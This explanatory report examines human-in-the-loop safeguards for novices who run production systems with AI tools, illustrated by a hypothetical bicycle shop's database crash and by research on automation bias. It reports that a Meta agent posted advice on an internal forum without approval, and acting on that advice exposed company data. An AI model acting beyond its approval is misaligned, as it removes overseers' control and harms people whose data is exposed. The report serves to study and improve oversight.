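# Human-in-the-loop safeguards for novices who administer production systems with AI

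## Production systems and the ways an AI tool helps to run them

A human-in-the-loop safeguard holds back an action on a computer system until a person approves it. The safeguard matters most on a *production system*, the live servers, databases and cloud resources that real users depend on. The *operator* is the person who runs or approves commands on that system. AI tools can now write those commands, and some can also run them, so people can operate production systems without knowing much about how they work. A *novice operator* does not know enough about the system to predict what a command will do to it, even if they have experience elsewhere. For example, a good web designer who has never looked after a database is a novice operator when they have to fix one.

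A human-in-the-loop safeguard relies on the operator's judgement, but a novice turns to the AI tool because their own judgement is not enough.

An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files or cloud resources itself. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026. But in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), only 20% of AI users had AI deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. That 20% is rough because respondents volunteer, mainly through Stack Overflow's own website and mailing list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. Both surveys also target people who write code, so they don't show how many novices run production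 systems with AI.

### Servers, commands and credentials

A hypothetical online bicycle parts shop runs its website on one rented server and its database of orders and stock levels on another. Both are production systems, so if the database stops, nobody can buy anything.

Many firms also keep a *staging* system, a copy laid out like production where people try a change before it reaches customers. It holds made-up or old orders, and anyone can break it and rebuild it. Testing there catches many problems, but only where the copy resembles production. Staging usually has less data and less traffic, so a disk that fills up in production may sit half empty in staging, and a clean-up that worked in staging can still go wrong in production.

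The operator works on either system by typing *commands*, lines of text that the server carries out. Some commands only read data, such as `df -h`, which lists the disks and how full each one is. These can slow down a busy server but don't change its data. Commands that write can change or destroy data. For example, `rm` immediately deletes the files listed after it, with no recycle bin to recover them from.

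Access depends on a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system and carries permissions. The server checks the credential but cannot check how well its holder understands the system, so an expert, a novice and an agent with the same key can do the same things. Often only the address and the credential separate staging from production. Commands are identical in both, and an operator who has connected to the wrong one may get no warning.

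When a shop rents servers from a cloud provider, the account holder can also create, resize or delete whole machines through the provider's web page, command-line tool or programming interface. A single command can delete a server together with its disk. AI agents can have the same access. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a guide to the company's agent for managing Azure cloud accounts, the agent can run anything that a person can run in Azure's command-line tool.

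Larger set-ups often use *infrastructure as code*. The operator keeps files that describe the servers and databases that should exist. A program such as Terraform compares those files with what does exist, then creates, changes or destroys resources until the two match. This makes a system easy to rebuild, but deleting a few lines from a file can cause the program to destroy a database.

### A full disk at the shop

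One Saturday the shop's database server runs out of disk space. The database can no longer record anything, so it crashes, and the shop stops taking orders. The operator, who built the website but has never run a database, asks an AI tool which files to remove.

The tool asks for a listing of the largest directories and picks out two. One holds 2 gigabytes of compressed system logs from last year, which would be safe to delete. The other, `pg_wal`, takes up 60 gigabytes. The tool describes its contents as old database logs and supplies an `rm` command to empty it.

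The directory holds the *write-ahead log* of PostgreSQL, the database the shop uses, so that description is only half right. PostgreSQL writes each change to this log first and to its main tables later. After a crash, it uses the log to restore changes that had not yet reached the tables. The shop's database has just crashed, so it needs those files now. Without them it will not start, and if somebody forces it to, recent orders may be missing and the tables may be inconsistent with one another. PostgreSQL's developers renamed the directory from `pg_xlog` in version 10 because, according to the release notes, users had mistaken its contents for inessential log files and deleted them.

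The 60 gigabytes are changes the database has been keeping for a second copy, which used to collect them. Somebody switched that copy off months ago without removing the setting that keeps the changes, so they have piled up ever since. The safe fix is to delete only the old system logs, or enlarge the disk, then start the database and remove the leftover setting. The database will then clear the surplus itself. Nobody could work out the cause or the fix from the directory's name or size.

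### Who does what

AI guidance can reach the shop's server in three ways, and the operator's part shrinks from one to the next.

In the simplest case, the AI is a chatbot with no connection to the server. The operator decides what to tell it, copies the command it suggests, and runs it with their own credential. In principle, this gives the operator a lot of control, since they can run only part of the command, look something up first, or stop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls this arrangement "AI-in-the-Loop", because the decision stays with the person, and lists its risks as human misinterpretation and over-reliance. For a novice, deciding to run a command can amount to little more than copying it. The AI's advice is also limited because it has only the information the operator thought to paste.

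An agent can type the commands for the operator. It connects to the server, runs the listing commands itself, and shows an *approval prompt*, which the person accepts or refuses, before it deletes anything. Microsoft's Azure agent works like this in Review mode, which Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends for production systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The operator no longer writes commands and only decides whether to approve the agent's actions, using whatever relevant knowledge they have.

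Most users still limit what their agents can do on their own. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Of these, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey. About 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent acts and the person watches. In Microsoft's Autonomous mode, for example, the agent executes immediately and reports what it did. The operator sets limits beforehand, watches the agent work, and can interrupt it. How useful it is to be able to interrupt depends on the speed of the action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, where a person may be able to adjust the settings in advance but cannot step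 in at the moment of braking. Similarly, if the agent deletes files, the directory is probably empty by the time the shop's operator has read the line on the screen.

According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. An operator who keeps the default settings can therefore end up watching the tool without having chosen to, and may not be asked for approval before each risky step.

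Product names for these modes differ, so it helps to describe an agent by what it can do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents in network and cloud operations, defines each level of autonomy by the agent's reading tools, its writing tools, and the gates it cannot bypass. At the shop, the reading tools list disks and directories, the writing tool deletes files, and the gate is the operator's approval of each deletion. Without that gate, the operator could only watch. An agent without the writing tool could still investigate and draft a command, but someone else would have to run it. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much weaker evidence for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs.

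### What "human in the loop" means

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase *human in the loop* to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. For production systems, it is more useful to define the phrase narrowly, as an arrangement in which an action does not run until a person has approved it.

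Baum and Laux put the same idea in causal terms. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. When a human is *on* the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can stop or change it. A simple test is whether a pending deletion would wait if the operator went to lunch. If it would go ahead, the operator was not in the loop, however closely they had been watching. An operator who types the command personally is also in the loop, since pressing Enter is the approval.

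The test applies to one action at a time. Microsoft's agent runs read commands immediately, even where a person must approve commands that change something, so the operator is in the loop for deletions but not for listings. This is a sensible division. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of set-ups that keep an agent working without step-by-step prompts, found human approval in 36% of a public collection of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production. It argues that a person should approve the irreversible step, because users trust plausible-looking plans too readily. At the shop, approving a plan to "free up disk space" is a much weaker check than approving the removal of `pg_wal`.

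None of this guarantees that the approval is any good. An operator who presses yes without reading is still in the loop, and Baum and Laux accept that consequence: a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine. They treat effective oversight as a further demand, for which the person also needs capacity, information and authority. The shop's operator has the authority. An approval prompt that shows only the `rm` command gives them neither of the others. (Even capable people approve carelessly when a tool is usually right, which is a separate problem of attention.)

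A human is in the loop only if they can intervene before an action takes effect, as when a deletion waits in a queue overnight until somebody releases it. An operator who reads about the deletion in a log, even a second after it ran, is only monitoring the agent, and can change what it does in future but can't save the files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions.

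The human in the loop may be the same person who made the request, as at the shop, where nobody else is involved. Review by a second person brings in someone who may know something the operator does not. Software teams commonly do this through code review, in which a colleague reads a change to a program before it goes live. But Wu and colleagues note that a shell command can have effects that never appear in the code. A colleague could read every line of the shop's website code and find nothing wrong. Some operators also have no colleague to ask. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 10.5% of respondents worked as an organisation of one, up from 3.9% a year earlier.

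### From request to damage

Between the operator's question and the lost orders lie five steps, and each one offers a chance to prevent the loss or reduce it.

| Step | At the shop | Controls that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The AI tool picks out `pg_wal` and writes the `rm` command | A check that flags *destructive commands*, those that delete, overwrite or expose something in a way that is hard or impossible to reverse |
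| Approval | The operator reads the command and accepts it | The approval prompt; a *dry run*, which previews the changes without making them; review by a colleague or another model |
| Execution | The server checks the credential and deletes the files | *Least privilege*, under which the credential carries only the permissions the task needs; *deletion protection*, a setting that makes a resource refuse deletion until someone switches it off separately |
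| Effect | The database does not start | A small *blast radius*, so that one mistaken action can damage little; *soft deletion*, which marks a thing as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set period |
| Recovery | The operator restores an earlier copy of the database | An *independent backup*, which the credentials able to delete the original cannot delete |

Controls on proposal and approval mostly work by giving someone better information, so they fail when a novice cannot use it. A dry run that accurately lists four thousand files in `pg_wal` is meaningless to the shop's operator. Controls on execution, effect and recovery do not depend on whether the operator understood what they approved. If the credential cannot delete database files, the `rm` command fails even if the AI tool's explanation convinced the operator to approve it.

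Somebody has to set up those later controls beforehand, though, and a novice working alone may not know they exist. An operator with full rights over the account can also switch some of them off. When deletion protection blocks a command, a novice may naturally paste the error message into the AI tool and ask how to get past it. Microsoft's own agent separates approval from permissions. The run mode determines whether the agent must ask before acting, permissions determine what it can reach, and it can act only if both allow it. Narrow permissions therefore reduce the harm that a careless approval can do.

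Recovery is the last chance to undo damage, and it is seldom complete. If the shop's most recent backup dates from Friday night, restoring it won't bring back the orders that came in on Saturday morning before the disk filled up. Those orders existed only in the database and its write-ahead log, so the operator will have to piece them together from payment records and confirmation emails.

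## What a novice operator cannot check

A novice operator cannot predict what a command will do to a particular system. Job titles and years of work have little to do with this, as the example of two imaginary helpers at the bicycle shop shows.

Suppose the shop's operator phones a friend, a senior engineer who has run large databases for fifteen years, always with MySQL and never PostgreSQL. MySQL also keeps log files for a second copy of the database to read, and she routinely deletes the old ones afterward. When the AI tool describes `pg_wal` as old database logs, the description fits what she knows, so she approves the `rm` command. She is a novice with PostgreSQL, and her MySQL experience makes the wrong advice more convincing to her.

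An experienced operator who doesn't know the system may still be safer than a beginner. Out of habit, she might move files to another disk instead of deleting them, so they could be restored. The definition of a novice covers knowledge of the system but leaves out careful habits, which can protect a system even when the operator's prediction is wrong.

The other helper is a part-time assistant in his first computing job, who has looked after only this server. He set up the second copy himself, so he knows what the database keeps in `pg_wal` and would refuse to empty it. He is not a novice for that command, but he would be one if somebody asked him to change the firewall, which he has never touched.

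Knowledge also goes out of date. If a colleague switched off the second copy while the assistant was on holiday, the assistant would still know not to delete the files, but he might look in the wrong place to find out why they were piling up. A fair test is whether the operator can correctly state, before running a command, what it will change and how to reverse it. Confidence is not enough, since the senior engineer also felt confident.

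### Two people who followed wrong advice

Amazon's retail website had a series of outages in early March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times's count of four high-severity incidents in one week. For six hours during one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices or their account details.

Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which outage this was. It said that AI-written code was not involved in any of the incidents. It described the cause of this one as "unrelated to AI", saying that its systems had let a user's error spread too far.

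The press reports suggest a wider problem. According to the Financial Times, a document for an internal review meeting at Amazon originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. CNBC reported on a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Amazon called the meeting routine and denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

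These accounts disagree about the wider pattern, but the account of the wiki incident comes from Amazon. Whether AI "caused" the outage depends partly on what "caused" means. The wiki page was out of date, the tool based its advice on it, the engineer followed that advice, and the company's systems let the damage spread. Avoiding any one of these failures would have prevented or limited the outage. The engineer might have made the same mistake by reading the wiki directly, but the page might have shown signs of age that the tool's answer left out.

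The Information first reported the Meta incident later that month. According to its report, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee then acted on the advice and that large amounts of company data became visible to engineers who had no permission to see it.

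ITPro reported that the exposure lasted more than two hours. The Verge reported almost two, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". Both statements can be true, because data can be open to people who shouldn't have access without any of them misusing it.

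The agent skipped an approval when it posted its answer, but a person carried out the step that exposed the data. That person fits the definition of a human in the loop, since the data would not have been exposed if they had ignored the post. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that either person was a novice. Someone who asks a question on a forum presumably lacks some piece of knowledge, but that is weak evidence that they are a novice. The incidents show that wrong AI advice can get past a person at a company full of experts, but not that inexperience was the reason.

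### The argument for safeguards

The case for giving a novice more than an approval prompt rests on four claims: AI guidance is sometimes wrong in a way that looks right, a novice cannot tell when this has happened, some of the resulting errors cannot be undone, and some controls limit the damage whether or not the operator understands the command. If all four hold, a novice's approval is too weak to be the main protection for a production system, which must rely mostly on those controls instead.

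### Advice that is wrong but plausible

The incidents at Amazon and Meta show that this happens, but two incidents are too few to show how often. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, come closer to a rate. In 2025 they gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running ShowNet, a network of about 700 devices that served Interop Tokyo, an annual exhibition of network technologies. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could search the network's design documents and run commands on its devices.

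The engineers rated 389 of the chatbot's answers and marked 124, about a third, as faulty or unhelpful. This figure is rough because they rated fewer than one answer in ten, and some bad ratings were for requests that required information the chatbot had no means of knowing. Nakamura and Eguchi found that 85.1% of the commands the chatbot ran had no syntax errors. That is weak evidence of safety, because a device rejects a command it cannot parse, and a dangerous command can have valid syntax, as the shop's `rm` command did.

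Models keep improving, and GPT-4.1 is old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody should apply these figures to current models, which may well recognise what `pg_wal` is. Improvement helps less when the model lacks the right information. If the wiki is out of date, or nobody mentions that the shop once had a second copy, even a very capable model can give bad advice.

An agent with access to the live system can check it directly. Bilal and colleagues recommend that agents treat runbooks (written procedures for operators) and support tickets only as leads, and confirm them against independent evidence before proposing a change. A chatbot with no connection to the server relies on the operator to paste in the right evidence, and a novice may not know what to paste.

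Better models weaken the case for constant checking more than they weaken the case for backups. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 AI-written commands a year. If one in 50 is wrong, the operator gets 20 bad commands. If a better model lowers the rate to one in 1,000, the operator gets one, and careful review of every command becomes much harder to justify. But that one command, arriving after months of good advice, could still delete the only copy of the database.

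### Whether working with AI teaches the operator enough

An AI tool might close the gap in a novice's knowledge by explaining the command or by letting the operator learn on the job. Two experiments with programmers are relevant, though neither involved a production system.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers as part of a research programme at Anthropic. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use a chatbot that could see their code and write a full, correct solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

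The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can find errors in code, probably the skill closest to spotting a bad command. The AI group also scored lower at every level of experience, including among people with seven or more years of coding. These subgroups were small, but the pattern fits a definition of novice based on familiarity with the system, since Trio was new to all the participants.

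Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

Quiz scores also varied with how people used the chatbot. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or fix their code, and their subgroups averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, and their subgroups averaged between 65% and 86%. The programmers chose their own approach, so perhaps those who would have scored well anyway were more likely to ask about concepts or for explanations.

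Still, asking for explanations seems like good advice for a novice operator if the explanations are correct. The chatbot in the trial could solve the tasks correctly, so its explanations were probably sound. At the shop, the explanation comes from the same tool that made the mistake, so an operator who asks what `pg_wal` contains is wrongly told that it contains old database logs.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. Fifty-four computer science students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other group used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code.

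| Question about the student's own code | Average score with agent | Average score with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the question about the two snippets, so students in the agent group could barely recognise their own code. But the agent made no difference on the questions in the bottom row, which are the closest to an operator's job. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how a website behaves. The result is a reason not to assume that using an agent makes people worse at predicting effects, but it may not carry over to production. The students had read every rule of a small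 game, whereas the shop's problem came from a setting that the operator had never heard of.

The study also measured the students' prior knowledge of web programming. In the agent group, those who knew little wrote code about as accurate as those who knew a lot, but they understood it less. A manager who looks only at the finished work would therefore struggle to tell who could be trusted to check the agent's next change.

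The students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores, so they had some sense of how well they understood. Novices have good reason to take feeling lost seriously, but they may still be wrong even when they feel fine.

There is much less evidence from operations. Bilal and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that junior operators may benefit from step-by-step guidance yet be less able to detect plausible errors. Their literature search, extended to late August 2026, found no study mainly about how people work with an operational AI agent over a long period. Nobody has properly measured whether operators get better at catching errors with practice or lose the skill from lack of use.

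The ShowNet ratings can't show whether junior engineers miss more errors than experts do. Juniors approved of 69.8% of the answers they rated, and the experts who ran the network approved of 71.2%. The advice may have been equally good for both groups, or the juniors may have approved of answers that an expert would have rejected. Juniors also tended to use the chatbot for learning and problem solving, while experts tended to use it for operational tasks.

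### Experts make the same mistakes

Experienced engineers at Amazon or Meta can also follow bad advice, and experts, like novices, have trouble seeing what an agent is doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115, about 70% of whom had worked in IT for six years or more. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure what the agents did out of view.

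This objection is factually correct, but it is a reason to apply safeguards to senior staff as well, especially when they work on a system they don't know.

When an expert misses an error, perhaps through haste or misplaced trust, a clearer warning or a slower approval step might help because the expert already has the knowledge to catch it. A warning that the command will remove the write-ahead log would stop an experienced PostgreSQL administrator, but the shop's operator would probably have to ask the AI tool what it meant.

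### A novice without AI may do worse

Without the AI, the shop's operator would still be a novice with a crashed database, and would probably search the web for how to free up disk space. PostgreSQL users were deleting these log files long before they could ask a chatbot for help.

The experiments support this objection. Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the students with an agent built a more accurate game in less time. At ShowNet, one junior engineer did the initial configuration of a network switch by asking the chatbot about each command, over 42 exchanges. Without the chatbot, the engineer might have needed a colleague beside them.

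But AI can raise a novice's average performance and still leave them at risk of a rare disaster. It may even increase that risk by encouraging people to attempt work they would otherwise have left alone or paid someone else to do. None of these studies compared how often novices damage live systems with and without AI, so the net effect on safety is unknown.

Balepur and colleagues gave all the students a second task, adding features to their game without the agent. The group that had used the agent earlier did about as well as the other group, with no significant difference. They started from better code, but their weaker understanding of it cancelled out the advantage. An operator whose agent has just broken the database is worse off than they were, because the agent has left a broken system instead of better code.

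The objection is therefore an argument against banning AI guidance for novices, but a weak one against safeguards such as backups. These safeguards help a novice who takes bad advice just as much whether it came from a chatbot or an old forum post.

### Errors that cannot be undone

An error in Shen and Tamkin's trial did little harm. The program failed, and the programmer read the error message and tried again. Most mistakes on a production system are like this too. If the shop's operator mistypes a directory name, the server usually returns an error that the directory doesn't exist.

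Fixing a mistake does not always undo the harm. Meta could close off the data once it noticed the problem, but anyone who had already read it still knew what it contained. A shop can restart its website after an outage, but some customers will have bought their parts elsewhere.

Whether an error is permanent often depends on preparation as much as on the command. Deleting the orders database is catastrophic if there is no other copy, but the damage can be repaired in hours if there is a recent one. This is a reason to keep backups and to place strict controls on a fairly small number of commands, but not to make a novice wait for permission to list the files in a directory.

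Permanent errors also make it harder for a novice to gain expertise. If Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn by hitting errors and fixing them, a production system is a bad place to learn. A novice can make the same errors on a staging copy with little harm. The shop's operator could empty `pg_wal` there and learn from seeing the database fail to start.

### Controls that work without the operator's knowledge

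The ShowNet chatbot's software could change the configuration of network devices, but Nakamura and Eguchi disabled that feature because a faulty change could have disrupted the exhibition. The chatbot could then no longer make a harmful change for a user who did not understand the devices. However, the junior engineer with the switch entered commands personally, so disabling the feature did not prevent a wrong command.

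The same limit applies at Meta. Tighter permissions for the agent might have kept its answer off the forum, but they would not have stopped an employee who had already read the answer and had the access to act on it. Preventing that would have required a control on the employee, such as a second person's approval before anyone opens user data to a wider group.

Amazon blamed systems that let one person's error spread, which implies that those systems should have contained the error whatever the engineer believed. The company also updated its internal guidance, which may help, but only if engineers read it and someone keeps it more current than the wiki.

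Choosing and setting up these controls still takes knowledge, but of a different kind. To reject the `rm` command, the shop's operator would have had to understand PostgreSQL's write-ahead log on a Saturday, with the shop closed and an AI tool confidently recommending the deletion. The instructions for arranging a backup are general enough to apply to thousands of similar shops, and the operator can follow them on a quiet day or pay an expert to spend an afternoon on it. A novice can still get this wrong, for example by never testing whether the backup restores.

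## Automation complacency and automation bias

The shop's operator approved a bad command because they did not know what `pg_wal` was. An operator who does know may still approve it if months of good advice have got them out of the habit of reading what they approve. Psychologists began studying this problem when pilots and plant workers started supervising machines, and they use two terms for it. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less because it usually works. *Automation bias* is giving automated advice too much weight, either by acting on it when it is wrong or by missing something it doesn't mention.

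Automation complacency concerns a person's attention, while automation bias concerns their decisions. An operator who has stopped reading approval prompts is complacent even when every command is fine, whereas bias does harm only when the advice is wrong or incomplete. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka divides the resulting errors into two types. A *commission error* is following automated advice without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

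Either error could happen at the shop. Suppose the tool describes the files in `pg_wal` as old logs, but the directory listing shows that the newest ones date from that morning. Even a novice could notice the contradiction. Deleting the files anyway would be a commission error. Or suppose an agent reports that the nightly backup has finished but doesn't mention that the backup file is empty. An operator who never looks at the file makes an omission error.

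Complacency and automation bias overlap because complacency leads to omission errors. But a person can show bias without complacency, for example by checking every date, seeing that this morning's files are not old, and still deferring to the tool. In later experiments, Skitka tried to establish whether people make commission errors because they fail to look for other evidence or because they see it and discount it. The answer matters for design, because showing the dates in larger type would only help people who fail to look.

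In most experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, the participants had the correct information on the screen and could understand it. The experiments therefore measure a weakness that novices have in addition to not knowing the system. Neither term covers an operator who reads a command carefully and approves it because they know too little to doubt it.

### Bainbridge's argument

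In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor things like temperatures and flows. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches for faults and takes over when one occurs.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that doesn't work reliably either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

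Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Someone who ran the plant well by hand may be an inexperienced operator again after months of monitoring. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to step in suddenly, after something has already gone wrong, has had no such preparation.

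Checking a machine's decisions is even harder. A firm installs a computer because the computer decides faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot follow the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

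Her paper draws on earlier studies and does not measure the size of these effects. The half-hour limit applies to an operator who watches an autonomous agent's actions scroll past. It fits less well when the agent asks for approval, because the operator will probably notice the prompt but may not read it. The points about skill apply in both cases, since an operator who no longer types commands still has to judge them, perhaps after an hour of other work and for a server they haven't looked at since last week.

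Bainbridge also reported concern that the automated plants of 1983, which were staffed by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills". Later operators would lack those skills because they would never have run a plant by hand. The shop's operator likewise has never run a database by hand and has no earlier skill to rely on.

### Steady tools make people look away

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how people perform when they supervise an imperfect program. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first of these experiments in more detail.

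Twenty-four adults steered with a joystick and kept fuel tanks at a set level while a program monitored four dials for them. Sixteen faults occurred on the dials every ten minutes, and the program normally corrected them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. All the participants knew that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

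The program's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of that group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes the groups did not differ significantly. After about 40 minutes, the people with the varying program were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. The people with the constant program had largely stopped checking for faults and caught far fewer, although both groups had been similarly good at spotting them by hand during practice. When the program shut down for the last 20 minutes, the constant-program group improved but did not catch up.

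People paid no more attention to a program that caught 9 of 16 faults than to one that caught 14. The usual account of complacency, that people relax because a program works most of the time, does not easily explain this, since the first program missed almost half the faults. Within that range, at least, people seem to have relaxed because the program performed consistently, whether well or poorly.

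When people had only the dials to monitor, they caught the program's misses very efficiently, however reliable the program was. An operator who does nothing but read approval prompts may therefore read them well, but one reason to give work to an agent is to do something else while it runs.

### Better on average, worse when the aid is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They steered with a joystick and pressed buttons whenever they passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced each event and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

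Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table uses the averages in Skitka's report to NASA, with some entries worked out by subtraction.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | 6.0 |
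| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. (The discussion in Skitka's report implies 35%, which doesn't match the 2.44 average.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

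Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them more on ordinary events than it hurt them on the twelve where it failed.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at 81% to 82% when it was 94%. A notice saying that AI can make mistakes would therefore have given them no new information. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

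Skitka's report also describes an experiment that tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

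Only the lesson about errors helped, reducing commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the ordinary training to 2.59. It had no effect on omission errors. Ordering people to verify made no significant difference, and neither did the word on the screen or a second crew member. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to work through, so one who paid full attention might have done better.

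### Attention as the common cause

In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both problems depend on attention. In their model, how inclined a person is to relax depends on the tool (such as how consistent it is), the person (such as their confidence in technology) and the situation (such as how much other work they have). Someone inclined to relax gives less attention to the underlying information. They may stop looking at it, or look at it without taking it in.

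When someone skips a check, the tool is usually right, so the lapse does no harm and the person learns that they could do without it. They check less the next time, a process the review calls "learned carelessness". If they notice a failure, however, they trust the tool less, and that trust recovers slowly.

This loop is a particular problem for someone who approves commands. If the shop's operator approves a harmless command without reading it, the result looks the same as if they had read it. They benefit immediately from skipping the check and may never learn about the near misses.

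Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. In one study they cover, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In another, a simulator displayed a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine. All the pilots shut it down, though in interviews they maintained that they would only have reduced it to idle.

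The review concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can still reduce the bias, however. Skitka's lesson about errors cut commission errors by about a third, which is a good result for a short explanation. But people who had received it still followed more than two in six wrong instructions, so an operator's training is not a sufficient reason to accept an untested backup or an over-powerful credential.

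### Wrong advice and experience in medicine

Radiology provides some of the clearest comparisons between beginners and experts. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and the radiologists believed that a new AI system had produced the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience.

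| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

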